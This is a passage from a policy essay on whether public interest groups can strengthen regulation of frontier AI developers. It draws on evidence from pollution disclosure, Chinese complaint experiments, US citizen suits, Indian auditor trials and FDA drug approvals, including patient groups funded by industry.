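Other lessons apply more easily to AI. Oregon's experience suggests that a group needs staff and money as well as rights. Evidence from the coal mines suggests that a developer whose staff feel safe speaking up may report more incidents without being more dangerous.

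An experiment could test how much a third party's effect on inspections depends on being at the workplace and at risk. OSHA could randomly assign inspectors at non-union workplaces to go alone, with an elected employee, or with an outside expert who has the same access. Researchers would then compare serious injuries, which are hard to hide, over the next few years. If the outside experts reduced injuries as much as the employees did, a well-informed group could plausibly do the same for AI. If only the employees made a difference, the case for a third party in AI governance would be much weaker.

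There are too few frontier developers to repeat this experiment company by company, but a regulator could randomise individual safety reviews. It could plant known faults in test versions of models or in their safety records, then see whether reviewers found more of them when experts from a public interest group took part. This would measure only detection. To learn whether a right to prosecute adds anything, researchers could compare trends in serious injuries in New South Wales, where unions have been able to bring safety prosecutions, with those in Australian states that left prosecution to the government.

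## Evidence from environmental regulation

American environmental law has let private groups sue polluters since 1970, whereas few labour laws let a union take an employer to court for breaking safety rules. Governments have also published large amounts of data about polluters and, for some rules, invited outsiders into the negotiations. Because governments have mostly tried these measures one at a time, researchers can see what each achieves without the others.

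### Publishing what factories release

Two years after the Bhopal gas leak, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. The register sets no limits on pollution, but its supporters hoped that neighbours, reporters and investors would pressure the worst polluters once they could identify them. King and Lenox later used the register's figures to judge Responsible Care.

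Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade, but researchers disagree about how much of the decline the register caused. It covered whole industries at once, which left no comparison group, and Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Companies also estimate their own releases. A factory can report less by changing its method of calculation, and it can stop reporting a chemical if its use drops just below the reporting threshold. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions that companies reported.

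### Complaints that everyone can see

China has better data. Automatic meters at 24,620 plants, which produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions, send hourly readings to public websites that also list the legal limits. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third of the firms still broke a limit in 2019. Almost all the large polluters visited for the study had the equipment to comply, but some switched it off at times to save energy. Local regulators could see this in the readings, but they were often lenient with important firms because local politicians wanted to protect production and jobs. This resembled capture, even if nobody paid a bribe.

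From May to December 2020, the researchers tested whether complaints had an effect. They randomly assigned each plant to a control group or one of two treatment groups. When a plant in either treatment group broke a limit, a volunteer recruited through environmental organisations complained about it.

| Group | Share of plants | Response to a violation | Daily violations compared with no complaint |
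|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 1/7 | None | – |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | A message or call to the regulator, the plant or both | 24% fewer |
| Public complaint | 1/7 | A post on the social network Weibo that tagged the regulator | 62% fewer |

The public and private complaints used essentially the same words. Private complaints to the regulator worked no better than private complaints to the plant. For half of the public posts, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to those posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant.

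The regulators already had the pollution readings, so the complaints gave them no new information, but they did make ignoring the pollution riskier. Buntaine and colleagues argue that public complaints shifted officials' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest, since a protest could end an official's career. New information can also help. The 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* describes an earlier study of severely polluted urban waterways, where citizens' monitoring reduced pollution when organisations shared the results with local governments.

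The experiment also tested whether complaints merely move inspectors from one workplace to another, a worry raised by the labour evidence. The researchers assigned 95% of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. If regulators had neglected the remaining plants, those plants should have broken limits more often in the cities with more complaints, but they did not. Sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower in those cities, although this estimate is imprecise.

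Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other countries. Chinese officials are unusually afraid of protest, whereas a regulator in California might ignore a post with ten likes. The complaints were also unusually accurate. Graduate students in environmental science checked each of the 12,596 apparent violations that the meters recorded and judged only 5,366 to be real, so a group that complained about every one would have been wrong more than half the time. Many of the false violations came from meters that kept running after a plant had stopped production.

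### Rating the regulators

A second Chinese experiment tested whether a third party could discipline regulators themselves. National law requires city governments to publish information about pollution, such as records of firms' violations and the outcomes of residents' complaints. A Chinese organisation, the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, rates cities on how well they do this. A city that fully obeys the law scores 60 and can earn up to 40 more points by making the information easy to use.

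Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, worked with the institute to rate 50 more cities. They published the scores of 25, chosen at random, and kept the others secret, even from the cities concerned.

| Average score | Before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with published ratings | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
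| Cities with secret ratings | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

Publication therefore raised scores by about seven points. The first-year result is statistically strong, but the second-year result is weaker, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

Anderson and colleagues explain the effect with a short model. A city saves money by breaking a national rule, but faces punishment if the central government checks. Checking costs the central government *c*. A violation costs it δ in public discontent, and it can recover a fraction *e* of that loss by enforcing the rule. If cities break the rule with probability *p*, a check is worth *p* × *e*δ on average. The central government is indifferent between checking and not checking when this equals the cost, which gives

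*p* = *c*/(*e*δ).

Suppose a check costs the central government 1 and catching a violation recovers 4. Cities will then break the rule a quarter of the time. If an outside group does half the work of checking, the government's cost falls to 0.5 and cities break the rule an eighth of the time. In this model, harsher punishment doesn't reduce violations, because the government responds by checking less often. That result assumes the government constantly adjusts how often it checks, but it helps explain why cheaper monitoring could matter more than a bigger fine.

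The evidence fits the part of the model about cost. Scoring one city took the researchers about a week of one person's work, which the central government would otherwise have had to do itself. They found little sign that the ratings increased public or media attention to pollution, and local officials seem to have worried about their superiors rather than about public pressure.

The study measured disclosure, so it doesn't show whether the air or water became cleaner. The researchers also picked the 50 cities where they expected ratings to work best, and even the publicly rated cities remained below full compliance after two years. Still, the study is direct evidence that a group with no power to punish anyone can improve a regulator's conduct, provided someone above the regulator has that power and wants to use it.

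### How a citizen suit works

American environmental groups can go to court themselves, without relying on a superior official. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let citizens sue polluters, and also sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it failed to carry out a duty. Later laws copied this provision closely, according to *Citizen suit enforcement*.

Congress acted partly because it distrusted regulators. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, quotes Senator Philip Hart's complaint that officials had long had "forceful court remedies" against pollution of Lake Superior. They had not used them, and the public had no similar remedy. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a citizen suit against a factory works roughly as follows:

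1. The factory's permit limits what it may discharge and requires it to measure and report its discharges. A group compares the reports with the limits.
2. The group notifies the company, the EPA and the state, then waits 60 days. During that time the company can fix the problem or the government can take action.
3. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation in court, the group can't bring its own suit, though it may join the government's.
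4. Otherwise the group can sue in federal court. It must show that the violation is likely to continue and that it harms at least one of the group's members.
5. The court can order the company to comply and impose a fine, which goes to the US Treasury.
6. The court can also make the company pay a successful group's legal costs.

Much of the evidence comes from the company's own reports. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists these reports and the ease of proving a violation among the factors that favour suits under the Clean Water Act. Violations are usually harder to prove under other environmental laws, where the standards are less clear and a group may need to pay expert witnesses.

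Congress considered but rejected giving citizens a share of the fines. That decision discourages people from suing for profit, but it leaves groups short of money for cases they might lose. Many groups settle instead, and a settlement can require the polluter to pay for environmental projects that the group runs. These payments may do more for a river than a fine paid to the Treasury, but they give the group a financial reason to settle.

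*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, a 2000 Supreme Court case, began much like the situation Ayres and Braithwaite feared. In 1992 environmental groups gave notice that they would sue a South Carolina waste company for discharging too much mercury into a river. The company asked the state to sue it first, to block the groups. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that the state had not prosecuted diligently, let the groups' suit proceed and eventually imposed a fine of $405,800.

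Other groups can't count on the same result, because most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have let a government settlement end a citizen suit, even when the group had sued first. This rule spares companies from defending two cases over one violation, but it also lets a friendly regulator protect a company with a lenient settlement. Whether the third party can do its job then depends on how closely judges examine the regulator's motives.

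Standing is a further obstacle. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), members of a conservation group said they had visited the habitats of endangered animals abroad and intended to return. The Supreme Court ruled that "some day" intentions were not enough without concrete plans. Groups can adapt, and Gardner mentions buying a plane ticket to the Everglades as a tactic, but small organisations find this harder. The Court was more generous in *Laidlaw*, where it accepted that residents had standing because they avoided the river out of reasonable concern about the discharges, although the trial judge had found no proof that the mercury had harmed the environment.

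### Whether private suits add to public enforcement

Citizen suits have not overwhelmed the courts. Gardner reports that judges rarely decide more than 20 Clean Water Act suits a year, whereas the EPA averaged 255 civil settlements a year between 2000 and 2005. *What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that all plaintiffs together, including the government, filed only 415 environmental suits in federal courts in 2022. Advocacy groups won about half of their cases, which suggests that they do not mostly bring hopeless ones.

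These counts understate the effect of the right to sue, because most disputes end after the notice and before anyone files a case. They also include many suits that have little to do with polluting companies. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that only 18% of environmental citizen suits over 16 years were against private parties, and most of the others challenged government bodies. Adelman and Glicksman (2020) studied suits against the federal government under two laws that don't deal with pollution, and found little evidence that these suits made up for a president's neglect of environmental law.

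Heavy pollution attracts both private suits and government inspectors, which makes it difficult to tell whether the suits themselves lead regulators to do more or less. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) addresses this problem by using differences between courts that make suits more or less likely but should not otherwise affect regulators. It finds that private suits caused regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions.

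The extra monitoring supports Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that a third party makes regulators more attentive. The fall in sanctions could be harmless if regulators drop cases that groups are already winning and spend the time on other work. It would be more worrying if regulators left punishment to groups that can afford only a few cases a year. Langpap and Shimshack studied the effect on public enforcement, so their result does not show whether rivers became cleaner.

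Gardner's findings are less favourable to the theory. Ayres and Braithwaite's game implies that rational groups would sue more often where regulators are weak. Gardner examined the notices that would-be plaintiffs sent to polluters from 2003 to 2012 and traced which led to lawsuits. Experienced groups were less likely to sue where the EPA had done little enforcement. They appear to rely on violations that the EPA has already found, because investigating from scratch is expensive. They also avoided areas with conservative judges. People who sued only once showed neither pattern, but they brought a minority of the cases.

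Groups also choose cases that matter to their members. Issues in Science and Technology reports that advocacy groups file most of their suits in the West, often over forests and other public land. The federal government concentrates on waste and pollution and sues more evenly across the country. Gardner likewise found few notices in Louisiana and Indiana relative to the pollution there. The right to sue therefore adds a second enforcer mainly where environmental groups are strong, much as Oregon's safety committees helped most where workers had a union.

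### A seat at the table

The American experiment gave affected groups a role in writing rules rather than enforcing them, so it is only indirect evidence about tripartism. In *Negotiating Regulations*, Harter (1982) complained that the usual federal rulemaking process had become slow, expensive and adversarial. He proposed that the agency and the affected groups draft proposed rules together.

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 set procedures for US agencies to negotiate draft rules with the people they affect. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) describes the safeguards. An agency must announce the negotiations, and anyone the rule might significantly affect can apply for a seat. The agency can refuse, but those it turns away may still watch. Once the committee agrees on a draft, the agency must publish it for public comment like any other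 proposal, and opponents can challenge the final rule in court.

In 1997 Cary Coglianese studied 35 negotiated rulemakings and concluded that they had achieved little. Negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3.0 for ordinary rules. Opponents challenged half of the EPA's negotiated rules in court, but only 26% of its ordinary rules and 35% of its major ones. Harter replied that Coglianese had used the wrong dates for some negotiations and had counted one that the EPA abandoned. He calculated that negotiation reduced the time by about a third, and added that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the negotiators had agreed.

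Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed more than 100 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations, then put the same questions to participants in six comparable ordinary rulemakings. The negotiators were more satisfied with both the process and the final rule. Of the negotiators, 62% had learned something new about the technical details, the issues or the other parties' positions, compared with 17% of participants in the ordinary rulemakings. Kerwin and Langbein found similar rates of litigation for both kinds of rule.

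These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests, because negotiation could teach participants a great deal and leave them more satisfied while saving little time and preventing few lawsuits. But participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of a good rule, since a deal at the public's expense could please everyone who made it. Freeman and Langbein answer that 48% of participants in negotiations complained of undue influence, about the same as the 44% in ordinary rulemaking. This is somewhat reassuring, though Langbein was assessing her own survey, and people who benefit from undue influence have no reason to report it.

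The survey gives stronger evidence about the cost of taking part. Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, while environmental groups were among the lowest spenders. Yet they reported committing about half of their available resources, compared with an average of 26% for all participants. Among environmental representatives, 41% thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business representatives. Similar gaps appeared in ordinary rulemaking, so negotiation did not create the imbalance, but giving environmental groups a seat was not enough to remove it.

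Seidenfeld, in *Empowering stakeholders; limits on collaboration as the basis for flexible regulation*, doubted that collaboration could work outside narrow settings. He thought the issue should be local, the groups should belong to a community willing to cooperate, and each representative should answer to the people they represent. He also thought mainstream groups must be able to exclude fringe groups that want the process to fail. He concluded that neither negotiated rules nor citizen suits had produced true collaboration.

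Seidenfeld's last condition conflicts with contestability, because the group that holds the seat could dismiss any challenger as a fringe group. If the groups already taking part decide who may join them, the firm needs to win over only those groups. A public body that awards the seat for a fixed term could exclude wreckers without giving that power to the current holder. Frontier AI also fails his first condition, since its risks extend far beyond any one locality.

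### Who pays the auditor

Regulators and outside groups often depend on audits, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how far audits can be trusted. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who told the truth risked losing the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher.

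For two years, the researchers changed the rules for some of the plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, while other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. Auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely passed. The plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show whether random assignment and central payment would have worked without the repeat measurements.

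The result is encouraging for state-only rules, because honest measurement gave the regulator better information and the plants a reason to comply, with no public interest group involved. It is also a warning for tripartism, because an environmental group shown Gujarat's original audits would have seen many plants listed just inside the limit and concluded that little was wrong.

### Measuring from outside the fence

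An environmental group that doubts a factory's figures can sample the river downstream or put a monitor outside the fence, then compare the result with the limit in the permit. A group worried about frontier AI can do something similar only with models a developer has released. For example, it could test whether a public chatbot will help someone write malicious software, but it couldn't test a stronger model the developer uses only internally, or find out how well the company protects its models from theft.

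Even with full access, a model's dangerous abilities would be harder to measure than sulphur dioxide. If testers fail to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A river sample can also mislead, but chemists know how large the error is likely to be. Few AI laws contain anything as definite as a discharge limit. A group that wanted to enforce a safety framework might have to persuade a judge that a company's precautions were unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that a measured discharge exceeds the legal limit.

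Some duties would be easier to monitor from outside, such as publishing a required framework or risk summary on time. A group could rate developers and their regulators on these duties, as the Chinese institute rates cities, without seeing a secret model. The ratings would expose a company that published nothing, but not one that published a false result.

To catch false results, someone has to repeat the tests. Under Google's proposed scheme, the developer would hire the annual auditor, an arrangement close to the one that failed in Gujarat. A regulator could assign auditors at random, as Anthropic has proposed. It could also pay them from a levy on the industry and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests without warning. A public interest group with the right to see both sets of results could then look for cases in which the two teams disagreed and the regulator did nothing, without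 having to test the model itself.

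## Evidence from pharmaceutical regulation

Patients and drug companies often both want a new medicine on the market soon, whereas environmental groups and polluting companies usually want opposite things. Drug regulation therefore shows both what a well-informed third party can achieve and how a company can recruit one as an ally against the regulator.

### No sale without approval

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to test the drug on patients and persuade the agency that it is safe and effective. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

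Revoking a licence is at the tip of the enforcement pyramid, and most regulators rarely do it. The FDA can keep a drug off the market by withholding permission, so companies have a strong reason to cooperate from the first trial onwards. Frontier developers face no similar approval requirement in California or New York.

The FDA finds it much harder to remove a drug once patients are taking it. In 2008 it approved the cancer drug bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, for advanced breast cancer on early evidence. It moved to withdraw that approval after concluding that a follow-up study had failed to confirm the benefit. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) reports that patients, relatives and others sent the agency more than 400 submissions, and that some questioned its right to come between patients and their doctors. The commissioner withdrew the approval anyway, but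 one official remembered the episode as "Armageddon". The agency has since preferred to let companies withdraw failed drugs themselves.

### AIDS activists and faster access

In the mid-1980s most people with AIDS died within a few years, and they had no approved treatment until 1987. The FDA often took years to review a drug, and patients could rarely get an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. Anthony Fauci, who then led the US government's infectious disease institute, says in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that these rigid methods worked well for other diseases but not for HIV, and that AIDS activists knew this.

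The best-known group, ACT UP, combined street protests with careful study of the rules. Its members came to the FDA knowing enough to debate trials with the agency's experts and propose alternatives, according to *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy*. Activists also helped set up trials in ordinary doctors' practices, which were cheaper and easier to run. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* traces several reforms to their pressure:

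- In 1987 the FDA set up formal ways for patients to get experimental drugs outside trials.
- In 1988 it began to speed up the approval of some drugs for conditions such as AIDS.
- In 1990 the government proposed a "parallel track", which would supply experimental AIDS drugs to people who could not join a trial while the trial was still running.

*Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits ACT UP's campaign with shortening drug approval by at least two years. Activists also persuaded federal agencies to include patients and lay experts in their decision-making bodies. They achieved this without any right to prosecute a company or veto a decision.

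The same pressure led the FDA to create accelerated approval. Normally a company has to show that its drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. An AIDS drug might raise a patient's count of immune cells, for example, long before anyone could tell whether it prolonged life. In return, the company usually has to run a further study after approval, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that study fails.

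Critics say that companies and the FDA have often neglected the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. Herder gives the example of gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2000. The confirmatory trial did not start until 2004, and it ended early because the drug showed no benefit and some patients had died from its toxic effects. The manufacturer, Pfizer, withdrew the drug in 2010, though a lower dose later proved effective and returned to the market in 2017. Over the first 25 years of accelerated approval, companies or the FDA withdrew only five of 93 such approvals for cancers and blood diseases. That could mean most of the drugs worked, but the FDA has also let many companies use the same surrogate in the follow-up study, and a study like that can't show whether patients benefit.

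The activists became more demanding. A long-serving official told Herder that when no treatment existed, HIV groups would accept almost any drug, but they later objected to new drugs with worse side effects and smaller benefits. By 2012, when 14 organisations supported a pill to prevent HIV infection, they based their case on the trial results, according to *Translating PrEP effectiveness into public health impact*. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect this of groups that deal with a regulator repeatedly and understand its evidence.

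### Seats for patients

The FDA gives patients and consumers formal roles on its advisory committees, panels of outside experts that review the evidence on a drug and vote in public. The law requires a consumer representative, and the agency has also appointed patient representatives since 1991 (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). A typical committee has about 15 members, so the two representatives are a small minority.

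These roles fall well short of tripartism. The representatives read only the papers prepared for the meeting, not everything the FDA has. They do not attend the private negotiations where the agency and the company settle much of the detail of follow-up studies, and they have no power to enforce the law. The committee's vote does not bind the agency.

The FDA usually acts as its advisers recommend, and did so in 75 of 88 cases between 2017 and 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. But the agency and its advisers look at the same evidence and might have agreed anyway. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only one study designed to separate the advisers' influence from such agreement. In that study, a larger share of votes for approval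 made approval more likely. None of the research they describe isolates the effect of the patient's or consumer's vote. That vote could matter in a close decision, and Kanter and Mankowitz note that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous.

The FDA can also choose not to consult the committees. Forrest and colleagues cite a study which found that the share of newly approved drugs that went to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. A public interest group in AI governance would have the same problem if the regulator could choose when to consult it.

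Patients' organisations have seats on the management board of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and on several of its scientific committees, including the one that monitors drug safety. A working party of patients' and consumers' organisations also advises the agency. For most of the EMA's history, however, patients had no member on the main committee that recommends whether to approve a medicine. Forrest and colleagues describe interviews from 2012 with 13 senior regulators at the EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which suggested that the EMA was more cautious than the FDA and more sceptical of patient advocacy. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a formal seat does not guarantee influence.

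### Who pays for the patient's voice

Many patient groups depend partly on money from the companies whose drugs they discuss. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 of the largest American groups, each with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. It found that 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and only one group said explicitly that it did not. At least 39% had a current or former industry executive on the board. Only 12% published a policy on conflicts between the organisation's mission and its donors' interests.

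Smaller groups also take industry money, but few rely on it. *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding*, published by MDedge, reports a survey in which the typical group had revenue of nearly $300,000. Of the 67% with industry funding, about one in eight received more than half of their income from it. Only 8% of leaders said they had felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests, though leaders may not notice such pressure or may be reluctant to admit it.

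Drug companies also fund groups whose members hold formal seats at the FDA's advisory meetings as patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz traced the affiliations of these representatives at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the donors included the company whose product was under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted a group as unfunded if they could not identify its donors.

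It is harder to show that the money changes what groups say. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites a review of four studies in which industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. But companies prefer to fund groups that already agree with them, so the groups might have said the same things without the money. Even then, the funding would matter because it can make friendly groups more prominent. *Pharmaceutical Industry Payments to Patient Organizations in Poland* (Makowska, Mulinari and Ozieranski, 2024) reports, for example, that ten of 273 funded organisations received 46% of the industry's payments between 2012 and 2020.

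McCoy and colleagues recommend a law that would make companies disclose their payments to patient groups, as France does. Disclosure would help a regulator decide how much weight to give a group, but it would not fund an independent group.

### Three contested approvals

Flibanserin (Addyi) is a pill for women with low sexual desire. After the FDA had rejected it twice, its owner, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, backed a campaign called Even the Score, which accused the agency of sexism because men had Viagra. Type Investigations (2016) found that a former head of the FDA's women's health office had worked for Sprout while introducing the idea to women's organisations. Board members of some groups later said they had thought they were supporting equality in health care, not a particular drug. The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even* says the campaign also paid advocacy groups to press for approval.

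In June 2015 the advisers voted 18 to 6 for approval, provided there was a plan to manage risks such as fainting. The consumer representative voted against, saying that women "deserve better" (Weber, *FDA panel backs 'female Viagra' approval, controversially*). The FDA approved the drug that August against the advice of its own reviewers, and within two days Sprout sold itself for about $1 billion. A later analysis found that the drug produced about half an extra satisfying sexual event a month, and sales were poor. Sprout's chief executive defended the campaign to the International Business Times as genuine patient advocacy. The women who testified were real patients, but Sprout had paid for some of them to be there.

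Eteplirsen (Exondys 51) treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Its maker, Sarepta, helped fund Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, a leading campaigner for approval, MDedge reported. Another patient group, the Jett Foundation, presented its own data during Sarepta's time before the FDA's advisers, which was probably a first, according to Pink Sheet's *Duchenne Group's Presentation Is Milestone For Patient Involvement*. Over a thousand people attended the meeting in April 2016. The main trial had only 12 patients, and the advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.

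The FDA's scientific reviewers also opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, overruled them, partly because she feared that Sarepta would run out of money before anyone could learn whether the drug worked. The reviewers appealed to the commissioner, who let her decision stand. Their complaints included her repeated contacts with patient groups. The required follow-up study compares doses and does not test whether the drug slows the disease, according to BioPharma Dive. Two similar Sarepta drugs, approved later on the same kind of evidence, missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial in 2025. Both remained on sale, and in 2026 the FDA agreed to consider them for full approval.

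**Aducanumab** (Aduhelm) was a treatment for Alzheimer's disease made by Biogen. Biogen donated to the Alzheimer's Association, which campaigned for the drug's approval, though the gifts were a small part of the association's income. In November 2020 the FDA's advisers rejected the key trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, by ten votes to none with one uncertain. Patient groups then held a "listening session" with the FDA's leaders. Herder quotes a senior official who said afterwards that patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty" for a drug that might help.

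In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. A congressional inquiry later found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with Biogen. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did more than the FDA to limit the drug's use, by restricting coverage to patients in trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

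These cases do not prove that patient groups changed the FDA's decisions. They attracted attention because they were unusual, and Woodcock and others had their own reasons to favour approval. Broader studies have found mixed results. Forrest and colleagues report that reviews were faster for diseases with wealthier advocacy groups, but a study of 376 advisory meetings found that favourable public testimony made no difference to whether the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendation. The cases do show that companies pay for advocacy, which suggests that they expect it to work.

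### Watchdogs that ask for withdrawals

Other groups press the FDA to be more cautious. The best known is Public Citizen, a consumer organisation and one of the twenty signatories of the 2026 letter to the Senate on AI. In 2022 it urged the FDA not to approve Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, because the evidence came from one small trial. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2024 after a large trial found no benefit, as Public Citizen's *Health Research Group Publications* records.

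A watchdog's main formal tool is the citizen petition, a written request that the FDA change a rule, add a warning or remove a drug. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) examined the 1,915 petitions filed between 2001 and 2013. Most came from manufacturers trying to hold back their competitors. Only 346 came from individuals, non-profit organisations and other petitioners outside industry.

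| Outcome by March 2016 | Petitions from outside industry |
|---|---|
| Granted in full | 5 |
| Granted in part, with a real change | 18 |
| Denied, or granted only on minor points | 181 |
| Still pending | 127 |
| Withdrawn or otherwise closed | 15 |

Petitioners succeeded in 23 of 204 decisions, or about 11%. (The article gives 12.7%, which does not match its counts.) Decisions took nearly three years on average, and most successful petitions led to a warning or a label change. Public Citizen filed four of the successful petitions. One of these, on the weight-loss pill sibutramine, was the only petition granted in full that led to major action against a prescription drug.

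Many petitions contained little evidence, so the low success rate doesn't show that the FDA ignored good evidence. Individuals filed 44% of the petitions, and some relied on anecdotes. Organisations or doctors filed 17 of the 23 successful petitions. The attorneys general of Connecticut and Illinois each succeeded with a petition that included professional data, after four of their earlier petitions without data had failed. Like the labour evidence, this suggests that a right to take part is of little use without expertise.

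The FDA also rejects petitions asking for enforcement action against a company, on the ground that the procedure does not cover such requests. Federal drug law leaves enforcement to public authorities, so a watchdog group that fails to persuade the agency can't prosecute the company on its own. Public Citizen first asked the FDA to ban the painkiller propoxyphene in 1978 and asked again in 2006. The drug stayed on the American market until 2010, five years after Britain banned it.

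Groups can sometimes sue the FDA instead, but so can groups with other motives. An association of anti-abortion doctors challenged the approval of the abortion pill mifepristone after the agency rejected petitions against it. A federal judge in Texas ruled for the doctors in 2023, but higher courts kept the drug available. Public Citizen (2024) filed a brief in the case defending the proper use of petitions, which it described as bringing the FDA meaningful new evidence about a drug. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the doctors had no standing, so the strict rules that hinder watchdogs' lawsuits also protected the regulator.

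### Fees, deadlines and empty desks

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but researchers disagree about why. According to Forrest and colleagues, one study found that the fees cut the average review time by 34%, beyond the effect of extra resources. Another found that reviews sped up because the FDA had more staff, regardless of who paid for them. In that study, every 100 additional staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, so Congress could have achieved nearly the same result with public funds.

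The deadlines may have made decisions worse. Approvals bunched up just before them, and drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and carry more risk, which would explain part of the pattern. Herder adds that officials rushing to meet the next deadline put off designing follow-up studies for drugs they have just approved. He would pause the review deadline until the company and the agency had agreed on a study.

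This evidence bears on OpenAI's blueprint, which would let a developer release its model if the federal evaluator missed its deadline. Drug companies at least have to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. New York's plan to fund its AI office partly from developers' fees looks less risky, as long as the state doesn't promise speed in return.

The FDA's recent history shows how quickly a strong regulator can weaken. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements in 2025. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in 2026, and in November the White House withdrew a nominee to succeed him. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner,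 2026). The FDA can still legally refuse a drug, but it needs people who can judge the evidence. Patient groups and watchdogs can supply some of that expertise, but not enough to make up for the missing staff.

### When users want the product

AI users may behave like patients when they would benefit from a model immediately and other people would bear most of the risk. An association of small businesses might oppose a three-month delay to a model that does its members' accounts, even if the delay is for testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Developers could encourage such groups with donations or free access, much as drug companies fund patient groups. Pressure would probably be weaker where users could easily switch to a model nearly as good.

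Pressure from users would be strongest over a model already in use. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. No regulator was involved, but one that tried to withdraw a popular model on safety grounds could expect the same reaction the FDA faced over bevacizumab. This is a reason to check models before release.

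Users who ask for less caution will sometimes be right. A regulator is likely to get more blame for allowing a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one, and the AIDS activists made the harm done by delay hard to ignore. A hospital that needs a new model to find flaws in its software could make a similar case. But patients who accept an unproven drug mostly risk their own health. People who want access to a powerful AI model can't accept the risk of a cyberattack or an epidemic on behalf of everyone else.

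A users' group would be more dangerous in negotiations than in court, because it could make a lenient deal appear to have public support. The flibanserin vote suggests giving users and the wider public separate representatives as a precaution. The women Sprout had flown in wanted the drug, but the consumer representative could still vote against it.

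## What civil society can now do about frontier developers

No AI law gives a public interest group all three powers of tripartism: access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to enforce the law. Groups do have a limited form of each, since they can read some of developers' safety documents, comment on draft rules and complain to officials. The European Union has done the most to include them, especially when it drafted a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models.

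### Drafting the European code

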